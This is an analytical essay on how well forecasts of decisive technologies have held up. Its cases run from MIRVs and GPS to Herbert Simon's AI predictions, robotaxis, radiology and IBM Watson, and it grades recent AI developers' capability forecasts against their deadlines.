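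The evidence on hypersonic missiles is indirect. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, which makes them hard to intercept. Lin quotes American officers and companies praising American missiles, but the combat results he gives are for Russian ones. Ukraine intercepted many of these, and the rest did about as much damage as ordinary ballistic missiles. American versions may do better, but the results count against the general claim that high speed makes a missile decisive.

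A new weapon can leave its owner worse off. Germany's V-2 ballistic missile and Me-262 jet fighter could do things that conventional weapons of the Second World War could not, but they were expensive and arrived late. Lin argues that Germany gained less from them than it lost by neglecting its conventional weapons.

### The fallacy of the last move

In 1969 the physicist Herbert York, who had been the first chief scientist of the Pentagon's research agency, described what he called the *fallacy of the last move*, the belief that a new weapon will give its owner a permanent advantage, as if the enemy would not respond. Lin's main example is the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target.

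The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains why they were attractive. The country had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads without new silos. The extra warheads could also overwhelm a Soviet missile defence.

In 1971 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, called MIRVs the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons, according to Lin. In June 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators he was confident that America would keep its lead in warheads throughout a newly signed five-year agreement with the Soviet Union, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. The agreement capped both countries' missiles on land and in submarines, allowing the Soviet Union about 2,350 and the United States 1,710 by Kieninger's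 figures. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the warhead lead at about 5,900 to 3,700.

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added roughly 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, it would not have closed a gap of 2,200 warheads until about 1978, even if the United States had added none. The agreement expired in 1977, so Kissinger's literal forecast probably came true, but the belief that MIRVs would restore lasting American superiority was wrong.

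Soviet missiles were also bigger. According to a declassified American paper in the National Security Archive, the largest had seven times the payload of the American Minuteman. The paper warned that without limits on MIRVs, the United States would move ahead in the early 1970s, but the Soviet Union could exploit its larger missiles later in the decade.

MIRVs made both countries less secure because they gave a large advantage to whichever side fired first, so each had a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With eight per missile, it would need only 250 and would have 750 left. According to the Department of Defense's official history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles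 with MIRVs could have wiped out the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

In 1969 the US government's own arms control agency warned that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978, and Gerard Smith, the agency's director, argued for a ban on MIRVs. By spring 1973 Kissinger was also looking for limits on MIRVs. His *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Nixon several options, including one that would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles while preserving the American lead.

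Kissinger later explained in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, why the government had gone ahead with MIRVs. It had doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. It had also been reluctant to give up its only funded programme for new offensive weapons during the Vietnam War, and the Soviet Union had ignored its hints about a ban. Only the doubt about accuracy was a forecast, and it was wrong. The other reasons would have favoured MIRVs whatever the forecast.

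MIRVs worked, and they gave the United States a temporary lead. Anyone judging a claim of military advantage therefore needs to know how long the speaker expects the advantage to last. A grader can check a prediction of a five-year lead, and it may be right even when a prediction of a permanent lead is badly wrong.

### The atomic bomb, precision weapons and GPS

The atomic bomb is probably the best candidate for a weapon that ended a war. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, nine days after the United States bombed Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan on 8 August, and some historians think this mattered more to Japan's leaders than the bomb did. The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration or an invasion. Critics have questioned whether the survey's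 interviews with Japanese officials support such a confident conclusion. It seems fair to conclude that the bomb contributed to the surrender, perhaps decisively.

Its later history is more like that of MIRVs. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear threats to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. Lin explains that those threats became less credible as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew in the 1960s.

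Radar is a clearer success, because it solved a problem that Baldwin and many others had thought unsolvable. It gave early warning of aircraft and ships and helped with navigation and targeting, from the Battle of Britain to the Pacific. Scholars argue about radar's contribution to the Allied victory, though less than about the bomb's.

Of the weapons that were expected to decide wars, precision weapons came closest to doing so. American planners developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, along with stealth aircraft and better sensors, to stop a much larger Soviet force in Europe. That war never happened, but Iraq's army followed the Soviet model, and in 1991 the American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait with very few losses. The coalition's troops were also better trained and fought in open desert, so the weapons weren't the only reason it won. In 2003 a more mature version of the same approach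 quickly defeated Iraq's regular forces but couldn't suppress the insurgency that followed. A claim that precision weapons would beat conventional armies was therefore much more accurate than a claim that they would win wars.

The American advantage in these weapons lasted for decades, far longer than the lead in MIRVs, but it may now be ending. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the United States no longer has a comparable lead in drones and AI, the technologies it says are transforming warfare.

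People expected too little of the satellite navigation system GPS. In the 1970s many people doubted that it would work, and in 1977 government auditors criticised the programme because the armed forces had not formally established a need for it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms and was difficult to use. GPS is now part of nearly every American military vehicle and delivery system, and the armed forces worry that they depend on it too much. The auditors were less wrong than this suggests, because asking for proof of a need isn't the same as predicting that nobody will use something. But if the government had waited until every sceptic was satisfied, it might have lost a very valuable system.

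### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara observed that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin thinks this observation, known as *Amara's law*, describes military technology well. Early forecasts focus on an invention's obvious use, which often disappoints because supporting technologies aren't ready. Over time people fix the faults and discover uses that nobody had planned. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, gave electricity as an example. Its obvious military use would have been to electrocute enemy soldiers, but its real value came from radios, radar, satellites and night-vision goggles.

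Testing the law properly requires short-run and long-run forecasts for the same technology, and the outcome of each, which these cases don't provide. The rail gun and SDI fit the pattern of early overestimation, but there is no sign yet that anyone underestimated their long-run effects. GPS fits the pattern of long-run underestimation, but many people underestimated it in the short run too. Air power fits best, because Douhet expected too much too soon and aircraft later became central to most major wars. However, their later importance doesn't make his prediction about civilian morale correct.

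Amara's law is also difficult to disprove, because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. Someone who still believes in rail guns can reply that the long run hasn't arrived. Lin also notes that people hear little about innovations that proved not to be worth the trouble, so the long-run surprises that come to mind are mostly successes. The law is a reason to be mildly suspicious of short deadlines, but it provides no estimate of how often dated predictions fail.

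### Why military planners are too optimistic

Lin attributes excessive optimism to psychology, culture and organisation.

Officials must decide quickly with incomplete information, so they take mental shortcuts. Someone managing a hypersonic missile programme might focus on speed, which is easy to defend to superiors, and neglect maintenance. Planners also tend to assume the best case and ignore how similar projects turned out, a mistake called the *planning fallacy*. One of Lin's examples is a plan to deploy a $175 billion missile defence for the continental United States within three years, even though earlier programmes ran billions over budget and some never delivered.

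People also demand less evidence for conclusions they like. Lin suggests this is how American officials persuaded themselves that the Soviet Union would take a long time to match MIRVs. Early results make the problem worse. A programme rarely gets money without some encouraging evidence, so officials who cling to their first impression will usually cling to a favourable one.

Military culture adds to this optimism. American soldiers learn never to quit or accept defeat, which is useful in battle but can make an engineer's warning sound like weakness. In the early 2000s the US Army began the Future Combat System, an attempt to build a network of light vehicles, drones, sensors and precision weapons. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the programme before it was cancelled. A study by the research organisation RAND found that managers believed they had to stay positive to keep people motivated,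 rather than dwell on problems. The Second World War also left many Americans convinced that technology wins wars. Lin argues that widespread belief in what radar and the atomic bomb achieved encouraged later optimism, whatever their real effects were.

Organisations give people reasons to exaggerate deliberately. A programme manager's first concern is to keep the programme going, and a candid report might help a rival take its budget. The armed services compete with one another for money, and politicians like weapons that bring jobs to their districts. *Strategic misrepresentation* is the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval, money or influence. Outsiders usually can't tell it from sincere wishful thinking, and Lin notes that both can affect an institution in the same way. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), he gave the simpler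 explanation that supporters of a new technology can describe its benefits and gloss over its difficulties because nobody has it yet.

These explanations are plausible, but Lin doesn't compare the weapons that failed with the ones that succeeded. The people who developed GPS and stealth aircraft presumably also had budgets to protect and a can-do attitude. If the same pressures affected both groups, they explain why officials make bold claims but not which bold claims are false. Lin accepts that some optimism is necessary, because nobody would build anything new without it. He cites one study that found overconfident chief executives are better at exploiting opportunities to innovate, and another that found overconfidence distorts their investments.

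He recommends independent technical reviews, and funding that increases only as prototypes meet agreed targets. Such checks would also help outsiders judge a claim, because an official whose weapon has just passed an independent review deserves more trust than one asking for the first year's budget.

### Counting the cases

Neither Lin's cases nor the famous successes above can show how often claims about decisive weapons prove right, and nobody seems to have compiled a full record of such claims.

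A researcher could probably build a record of such claims from congressional hearings on the defence budget, where officials describe their programmes every year. Resor's 1966 statement comes from one of these hearings. The researcher could list every weapon that officials called revolutionary or decisive in the hearings of, say, the 1980s, including weapons since forgotten, and record whether the armed forces deployed each one, how many they bought, and what happened when they used it.

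Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, one of the writers whose forecasts Kott and Perconti graded, has come closest to a systematic count. In the 1990s many American analysts believed that a "revolution in military affairs" was under way. Computing power was doubling every 18 to 24 months, and some argued that rockets, ground vehicles and other technologies were starting to advance at a similar pace. They imagined light vehicles that would replace tanks and rely on speed and good sensors to survive, and detectors that would make the oceans transparent.

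O'Hanlon was sceptical. In a book published in 2000, he predicted whether each of 29 types of military technology would make moderate, high or revolutionary progress by 2020. He consulted experts, looked at what laboratories were working on and checked whether the claims were physically possible. For example, he saw little prospect of making the oceans transparent to sensors, because light and radio waves barely penetrate water beyond 100 or 200 metres. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018), he gave his own predictions an A-minus.

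| Progress predicted in 2000 | Technologies | Rating unchanged in 2018 | Prediction too high | Prediction too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

He kept 19 of the 29 ratings, or 66%, but none of his eight predictions of high progress. Seven of the ten ratings he changed had been too optimistic, including those for chemical sensors, laser communications and nonlethal weapons, even though he had set out to challenge other people's optimism.

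An A-minus looks generous, because predicting moderate progress for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of O'Hanlon's revised ratings, or 83%. But that forecast would have missed the revolutionary progress in computers, which O'Hanlon predicted correctly. The 83% figure doesn't reflect the importance of that miss, because it counts every technology equally and computers mattered far more than most of the others.

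The categories are also subjective and imprecise, as O'Hanlon admits. Roughly, moderate progress improves a weapon's performance by up to a few tens of percent, high progress improves it by 50% to 100%, and revolutionary progress lets forces do important things they previously couldn't attempt. He applied them to his own work two years before the forecast period ended.

His caution was justified for some of the weapons in Lin's list. He predicted only moderate progress in electric guns and lasers, and kept both ratings in 2018. In 2017, a Navy programme officer was still calling the rail gun a "revolutionary leap". Here, an analyst who compared many technologies did better than an officer responsible for one of them, but two ratings are too few to show that outsiders usually do better.

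O'Hanlon graded how fast technologies advanced, so his score doesn't measure how often predicted breakthroughs decide wars. He correctly predicted rapid progress in computers but didn't foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that used them. Armed forces put computers into almost everything they operated, with little thought about how an enemy might attack them. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential military development of the period, yet both of his computer forecasts count as correct. He also underestimated drones, partly because he had looked at each technology separately and missed how small, cheap computers would improve the others. The wars after 2001 also gave the American military an urgent reason to use drones, which he couldn't have foreseen by studying laboratory research in 2000.

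## Earlier promises that AI would transform a field by a given date

Researchers have predicted since the 1950s that AI would soon take over some kind of work. Many of their deadlines have passed, and these predictions are a closer comparison for today's developer claims than forecasts about rail guns or farming. Some failed because the machine couldn't do the task, and others because it made too many mistakes, regulators stopped it, or the task was only part of somebody's job.

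### Herbert Simon's forecasts

In 1957, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the talk's four predictions, all for "within ten years", or by 1967.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
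| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but a person had posed it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Not by 1967; later verdicts depend on the critic |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about such programs | Never happened, though some theories take this form |

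The chess prediction came true about 30 years after Simon's ten-year deadline. *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, attributes the miss to a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. Deep Blue won without solving that problem, largely by using special hardware to search about 200 million positions a second.

Early AI researchers thought that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history of the period quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old AI forecasts. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Simon's most famous prediction eventually came true without the consequence that had made it seem important.

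Simon had little evidence to extrapolate from. He could point to programs that proved theorems in logic, played fair checkers and told the letter A from the letter O, and he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". None of his four predictions came true by the deadline he had set, but he never conceded that he had been wrong. In emails published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

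Simon's other well-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 if the forecast dates from 1965.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon also expected people to keep doing some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services. Simon reasoned that businesses would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest. For example, if a machine does accounts at a tenth of the cost of a clerk but digs a ditch only slightly more cheaply than a labourer, a firm with few machines will use them for accounts.

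Simon began the sentence with "technologically", and his phrase "any work" describes what machines would be able to do, regardless of how firms used them. The context shows that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but his claim about capability was badly wrong in both 1980 and 1985.

### What other early researchers expected

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making an even bolder prediction, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he probably didn't say it. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing. A grader should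 leave that quotation out of the record.

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, 24 years away. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing, but eleven years of research had not shortened his estimate of the time remaining.

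These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. A survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Only 27% answered within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Judging the whole field by Simon's and Minsky's forecasts would therefore overstate how wrong it was.

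### The Armstrong and Sotala database

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of such forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human ability.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which the speaker gave a 50% chance. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or for something slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged. He and Kaj Sotala then drew three conclusions:

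- Experts disagreed widely, and their dates were often 50 years apart.
- Experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. The date was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 others (39%).
- The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so recent forecasters might be repeating old mistakes.

The second conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the "expert authority" column in the published spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert opinion instead of, say, a model. No column recorded whether the speaker was an expert. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers as an expert. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala (2016),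 in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what his coding meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

Armstrong then counted again, this time by the speaker's field and with a slightly wider range of 10 to 25 years.

| Group | Date 10–25 years away | Date more than 75 years away |
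|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He thought every group except "others" still favoured the 10-to-25-year range, though he called the data incredibly sparse. The pattern is clear for people working on AGI and fairly weak for other AI researchers. So predictions do differ with expertise, or at least with choice of field, contrary to what the 2012 paper reported. The recount can't show which group is more accurate.

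The database has other weaknesses. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things, and added a few missing predictions. This left 65, down from about 95. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the predictions worked for an institute with ties to the futurists, and might have found different predictions if they had known different people.

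AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, by roughly a decade. AI Impacts suggests that one reason is selection bias, because people with surprising views are keener to publicise them. This probably applies to executives too.

The 15 failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because no machine with general human ability existed in 2012 and every prediction with an earlier date therefore had to be wrong. Until such a machine exists, the success rate for these predictions will be zero, however close the machine is. Most of the other predictions were not yet due, and the median date in the original collection was 2030. The database is good evidence that forecasters disagreed and that many favored dates about twenty years away, but it is poor evidence about the reliability of a developer's forecast for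 two years away.

### Self-driving cars

Predictions about self-driving cars have much shorter deadlines, and several of them concern the speaker's own product.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Situation at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | 2017 | Trial rides for the public in Phoenix with safety drivers |
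| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant attention |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service | 2021 | None in service |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | Almost no such rides |
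| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None |
| Musk, July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | A small service with Tesla staff in the cars |

Musk repeated his promise nearly every year. Between October 2015 and October 2024, he made at least 21 predictions that Teslas would drive themselves by a given date before 2026. One came partly true in November 2022, when Tesla released a supervised version widely in North America. The other 20 were wrong. Most of them repeated the same belief, but he had many chances to correct it and kept giving a date one or two years away.

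Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. According to InsideEVs (2025), the plan was for a safety operator to ride in the passenger seat until the software improved enough to make the operator unnecessary. The operator was still needed at the end of the year. *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) lists robotaxis, robots and AI models among the promises Musk missed that year. His record on cars is therefore relevant to his dates for superintelligence, though it is a poor guide to other developers' forecasts.

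Some of Musk's predictions came true. In June 2025 he gave a date later that month for the first Tesla to drive itself from the factory to a customer, and the car made the trip of about 15 miles on time. In January 2026 he said that production of the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, at a very slow rate. He made both predictions at most a few months ahead, about work that Tesla had nearly finished.

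Tesla began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026, and by November it was doing so in eight metropolitan areas, mostly in small parts of them. Texas had authorised 811 Tesla vehicles for driverless operation by late October, compared with the million that Musk had promised for 2020. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, is far ahead. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and in October 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in the United States.

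Even Waymo is well behind its own plans. In 2018 it said it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars over about two years, enough for a potential million trips a day. It has since reached half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. The 2018 figure described capacity and was not a firm forecast of demand, but anyone who planned around it would have expected a business fourteen times as large, several years sooner.

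The main obstacle was reliability. Cars could handle most driving years before anyone could safely remove the driver. Musk said in 2017 that nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. At Waymo's present volume, one crash per thousand rides would mean 500 crashes a week. In January 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles, compared with about once every 200,000 miles for human drivers, counting unreported crashes. The estimate covers a small fleet, but it suggests why Tesla was slow to remove its safety monitors.

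Musk often named regulators as the main uncertainty. Regulation did delay some services, but it can't explain most of Tesla's delay, since Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver from 2020. Permits also depend on how reliable the cars are. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year.

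Tesla investors sued over Musk's timelines, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024 after Tesla successfully argued that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. An investor who relies on a chief executive's date may therefore have no legal remedy if the date proves wrong.

### Radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He worked part-time for Google at the time but wasn't selling a radiology product.

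He was partly right about capability. In January 2020, well within the five years, researchers at Google and several hospitals reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. But radiologists also read scans of the brain, lungs and joints, and have to notice problems that nobody was looking for. No system could do all of this better than radiologists by 2021.

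Hospitals also adopted many of the tools. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, far more than for any other medical specialty. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, reported in 2023, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% without missing more cancers at screening.

The advice about training was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

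His main mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. A 2013 study found that radiologists in Vancouver spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advised other doctors, supervised scans, performed procedures and taught. If AI had taken over all the interpretation and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed about 64% as many radiologists. A rise of about 56% in the remaining work would then have kept all of them employed, and demand for scans has been growing for decades.

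Liability slows change as well. If software misses a tumour, the patient may sue, so hospitals usually want a doctor to sign the report. Regulators have begun to make narrow exceptions. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. A radiologist still reads any X-ray that might show a problem.

Radiology training in the United States takes about five years. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would have had no new radiologists from 2022, during a shortage.

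### IBM's Watson and cancer

In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon began adapting it for medicine. In 2013 IBM and MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, announced that the hospital was using Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer. They gave no date for any specific result, so the announcement can't be graded as a forecast.

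IBM did make a smaller promise with a deadline. In June 2017 it said that Watson for Oncology, its product for recommending treatments, would cover at least 12 types of cancer by the end of the year. These types made up 80% of the world's cancer cases. IBM seems to have kept this promise, since by 2018 it was claiming 13 types. But the promise was only about how many cancers the product had advice for, so keeping it doesn't show whether the advice helped patients.

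The Watson project at MD Anderson ended without becoming part of routine care. An audit by the University of Texas found that the hospital had spent $62 million on it. The auditors examined contracts and spending and gave no opinion on the technology. One obstacle was that the hospital had switched to a new electronic records system that didn't work with Watson.

The technology also had serious problems. Watson for Oncology learned largely from the treatment preferences of doctors at one New York hospital, often for invented patients. Its recommendations matched those of local doctors in 93% of breast cancer cases at a hospital in India, but in only about a third of cases at one in Denmark. Neither figure measures whether patients lived longer. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, although IBM's partner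 hospital said these came from tests and had not reached real patients.

Watson's failure was mainly one of capability, unlike the failures in driving and radiology. Answering quiz questions mostly requires finding facts that someone has already written down. Cancer doctors must make sense of incomplete records and choose between treatments when the evidence is unclear, and Watson's success at the quiz gave little reason to think it could do this. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

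### How to grade a late arrival

In 2019, Musk's record might have led a city planner to conclude that driverless taxis would never come, but Waymo was offering them a year later. Counting a late arrival as a success can also mislead people. Ford and Volkswagen were probably right that profitable driverless cars were possible, but they did not recover the billions of dollars they put into Argo AI, a self-driving company. They closed it in 2022 because such cars still seemed too far away.

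A predicted technology may also arrive in a much more limited form than the forecast described. Musk's 2015 forecast of "complete autonomy" came true about eight years late if Tesla's first rides without a monitor count. On a strict reading it hasn't come true, because those rides covered part of one city and Tesla still required private owners to supervise their cars.

Whether a prediction came true can also depend on who was meant to deliver the result. In October 2014 Musk predicted that "we'll be able to achieve true autonomous driving" by 2023, so that a passenger could sleep on the way. If "we" meant the car industry, Waymo's service in Phoenix arguably fulfilled the prediction in 2020, within a small area, but if it meant Tesla, the prediction failed. Similarly, a later language model that gives good cancer advice would show that IBM's idea for Watson was sound, but the hospitals that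 bought Watson had paid for IBM's product.

Amara's law has the weakness of allowing forecasts unlimited time. One way to give credit for a near miss but keep a limit is to set a second deadline that gives the forecast twice its original time. Brin's five years ended in 2017, so his second deadline would have been 2022. Waymo's driverless service met that deadline, even if rides with a safety driver don't count. Musk's two-year forecast of December 2015 would have had until the end of 2019, and Simon's chess forecast until 1977. Both would still have missed, Musk's by at least six years and Simon's by about twenty.

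## The record of today's AI developers

Predictions about today's AI systems usually have deadlines of a year or two, so many are already due. The table below covers claims made since 2023 by AI companies, their leaders or their researchers, with deadlines no later than early 2027. It is a convenience sample of claims that are well known or appear in published collections, and a search of every interview would find many more. The verdicts are as of early December 2026 and count near misses as misses.

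| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Outcome | Confidence in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed | Fairly high |
| Victor Taelin, Higher Order Company, 2024 | His company will have AGI that proves theorems as well as he does | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed | High |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Adoption | End of 2025 | Partly true, at a few software firms | Low |
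| Altman, same sentence | Agents may "materially change the output of companies" | Effect | End of 2025 | Little sign of it by then | Low |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | AI that can do the work of a mid-level engineer | Capability | End of 2025 | Probably missed | Medium |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Capability | About March 2027 | Still open, probably a miss | Medium |
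| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | Capability | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed | High |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, 2025 | AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | Capability | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed | High |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, 2025 | Models that can work alone for eight hours | Capability | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% reliability but not at 80% | Medium |
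| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated research intern" (a goal) | Capability | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition and measurements | Low |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | Capability | End of 2026 | Met and exceeded | High |
| Anthropic, plan for 2026 | Tenfold growth in a year | Adoption | End of 2026 | Far too low in the first quarter | Medium |

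Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was a claim about adoption, and it came true at his own company 8 to 12 months late.

Anonymous scorecards are useful only for finding predictions. For example, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 claims by 30 people but includes only misses, so it can't show how often such predictions come true.

### Machines smarter than any person

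According to Keenable, Musk said in 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter" within five years. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single person in 2025, and in 2025 he said this would happen that year or the next. Since 2024 his predicted date has stayed about a year away, while his wording has gone from "probably" to "for sure", although a forecaster who was learning from his misses would normally become less certain.

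The 2024 claim is hard to grade because Musk didn't explain what he meant by "smarter". *2025 in AI predictions* marks it "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. The 2025 claim is easier to grade because, by Musk's definition of superintelligence, a single task that some person still does better than AI is enough to refute it. Writing is probably such a task. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still thought AI was "remarkably bad" at it (*AI #196*).

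Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division. His claim is about how long a system can work without going wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure this with a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives METR's figure for the best model of early 2026 as four hours at 80% success. Models have improved since, but nothing suggests they can work indefinitely.

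Taelin, who runs a small firm, made a much more careful forecast. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his firm would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) as competently as he could. The firm didn't have it by then, so he was wrong despite having a clear test, inside knowledge and money at risk. In 2025 he predicted that AGI would more likely than not come in 2026.

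### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic published two versions of its forecast in March 2025. In a post on its website, it wrote that it expected powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post announced a formal submission to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Only the website version would count as a forecast under Mullins's rules.

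Anthropic's leaders weren't consistent either. Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave Politico the website's dates but called them a "notion" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That same month, Amodei said Nobel-level models were two to four years away, which means between March 2027 and March 2029. The website's forecast was therefore the boldest. It is still fair to grade Anthropic on it, because the company chose to publish it, but a miss would be weaker evidence about Amodei's own judgement.

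Amodei's later statements point to later dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further. In June he thought powerful AI was likely if the trend of larger models performing better continued for "only a year or two longer", which suggests mid-2027 to mid-2028. Part of this shift may only be a change in wording, since the June statement is conditional. If the shift reflects his real expectation, his predicted date became later by very roughly a year in the fifteen months after March 2025.

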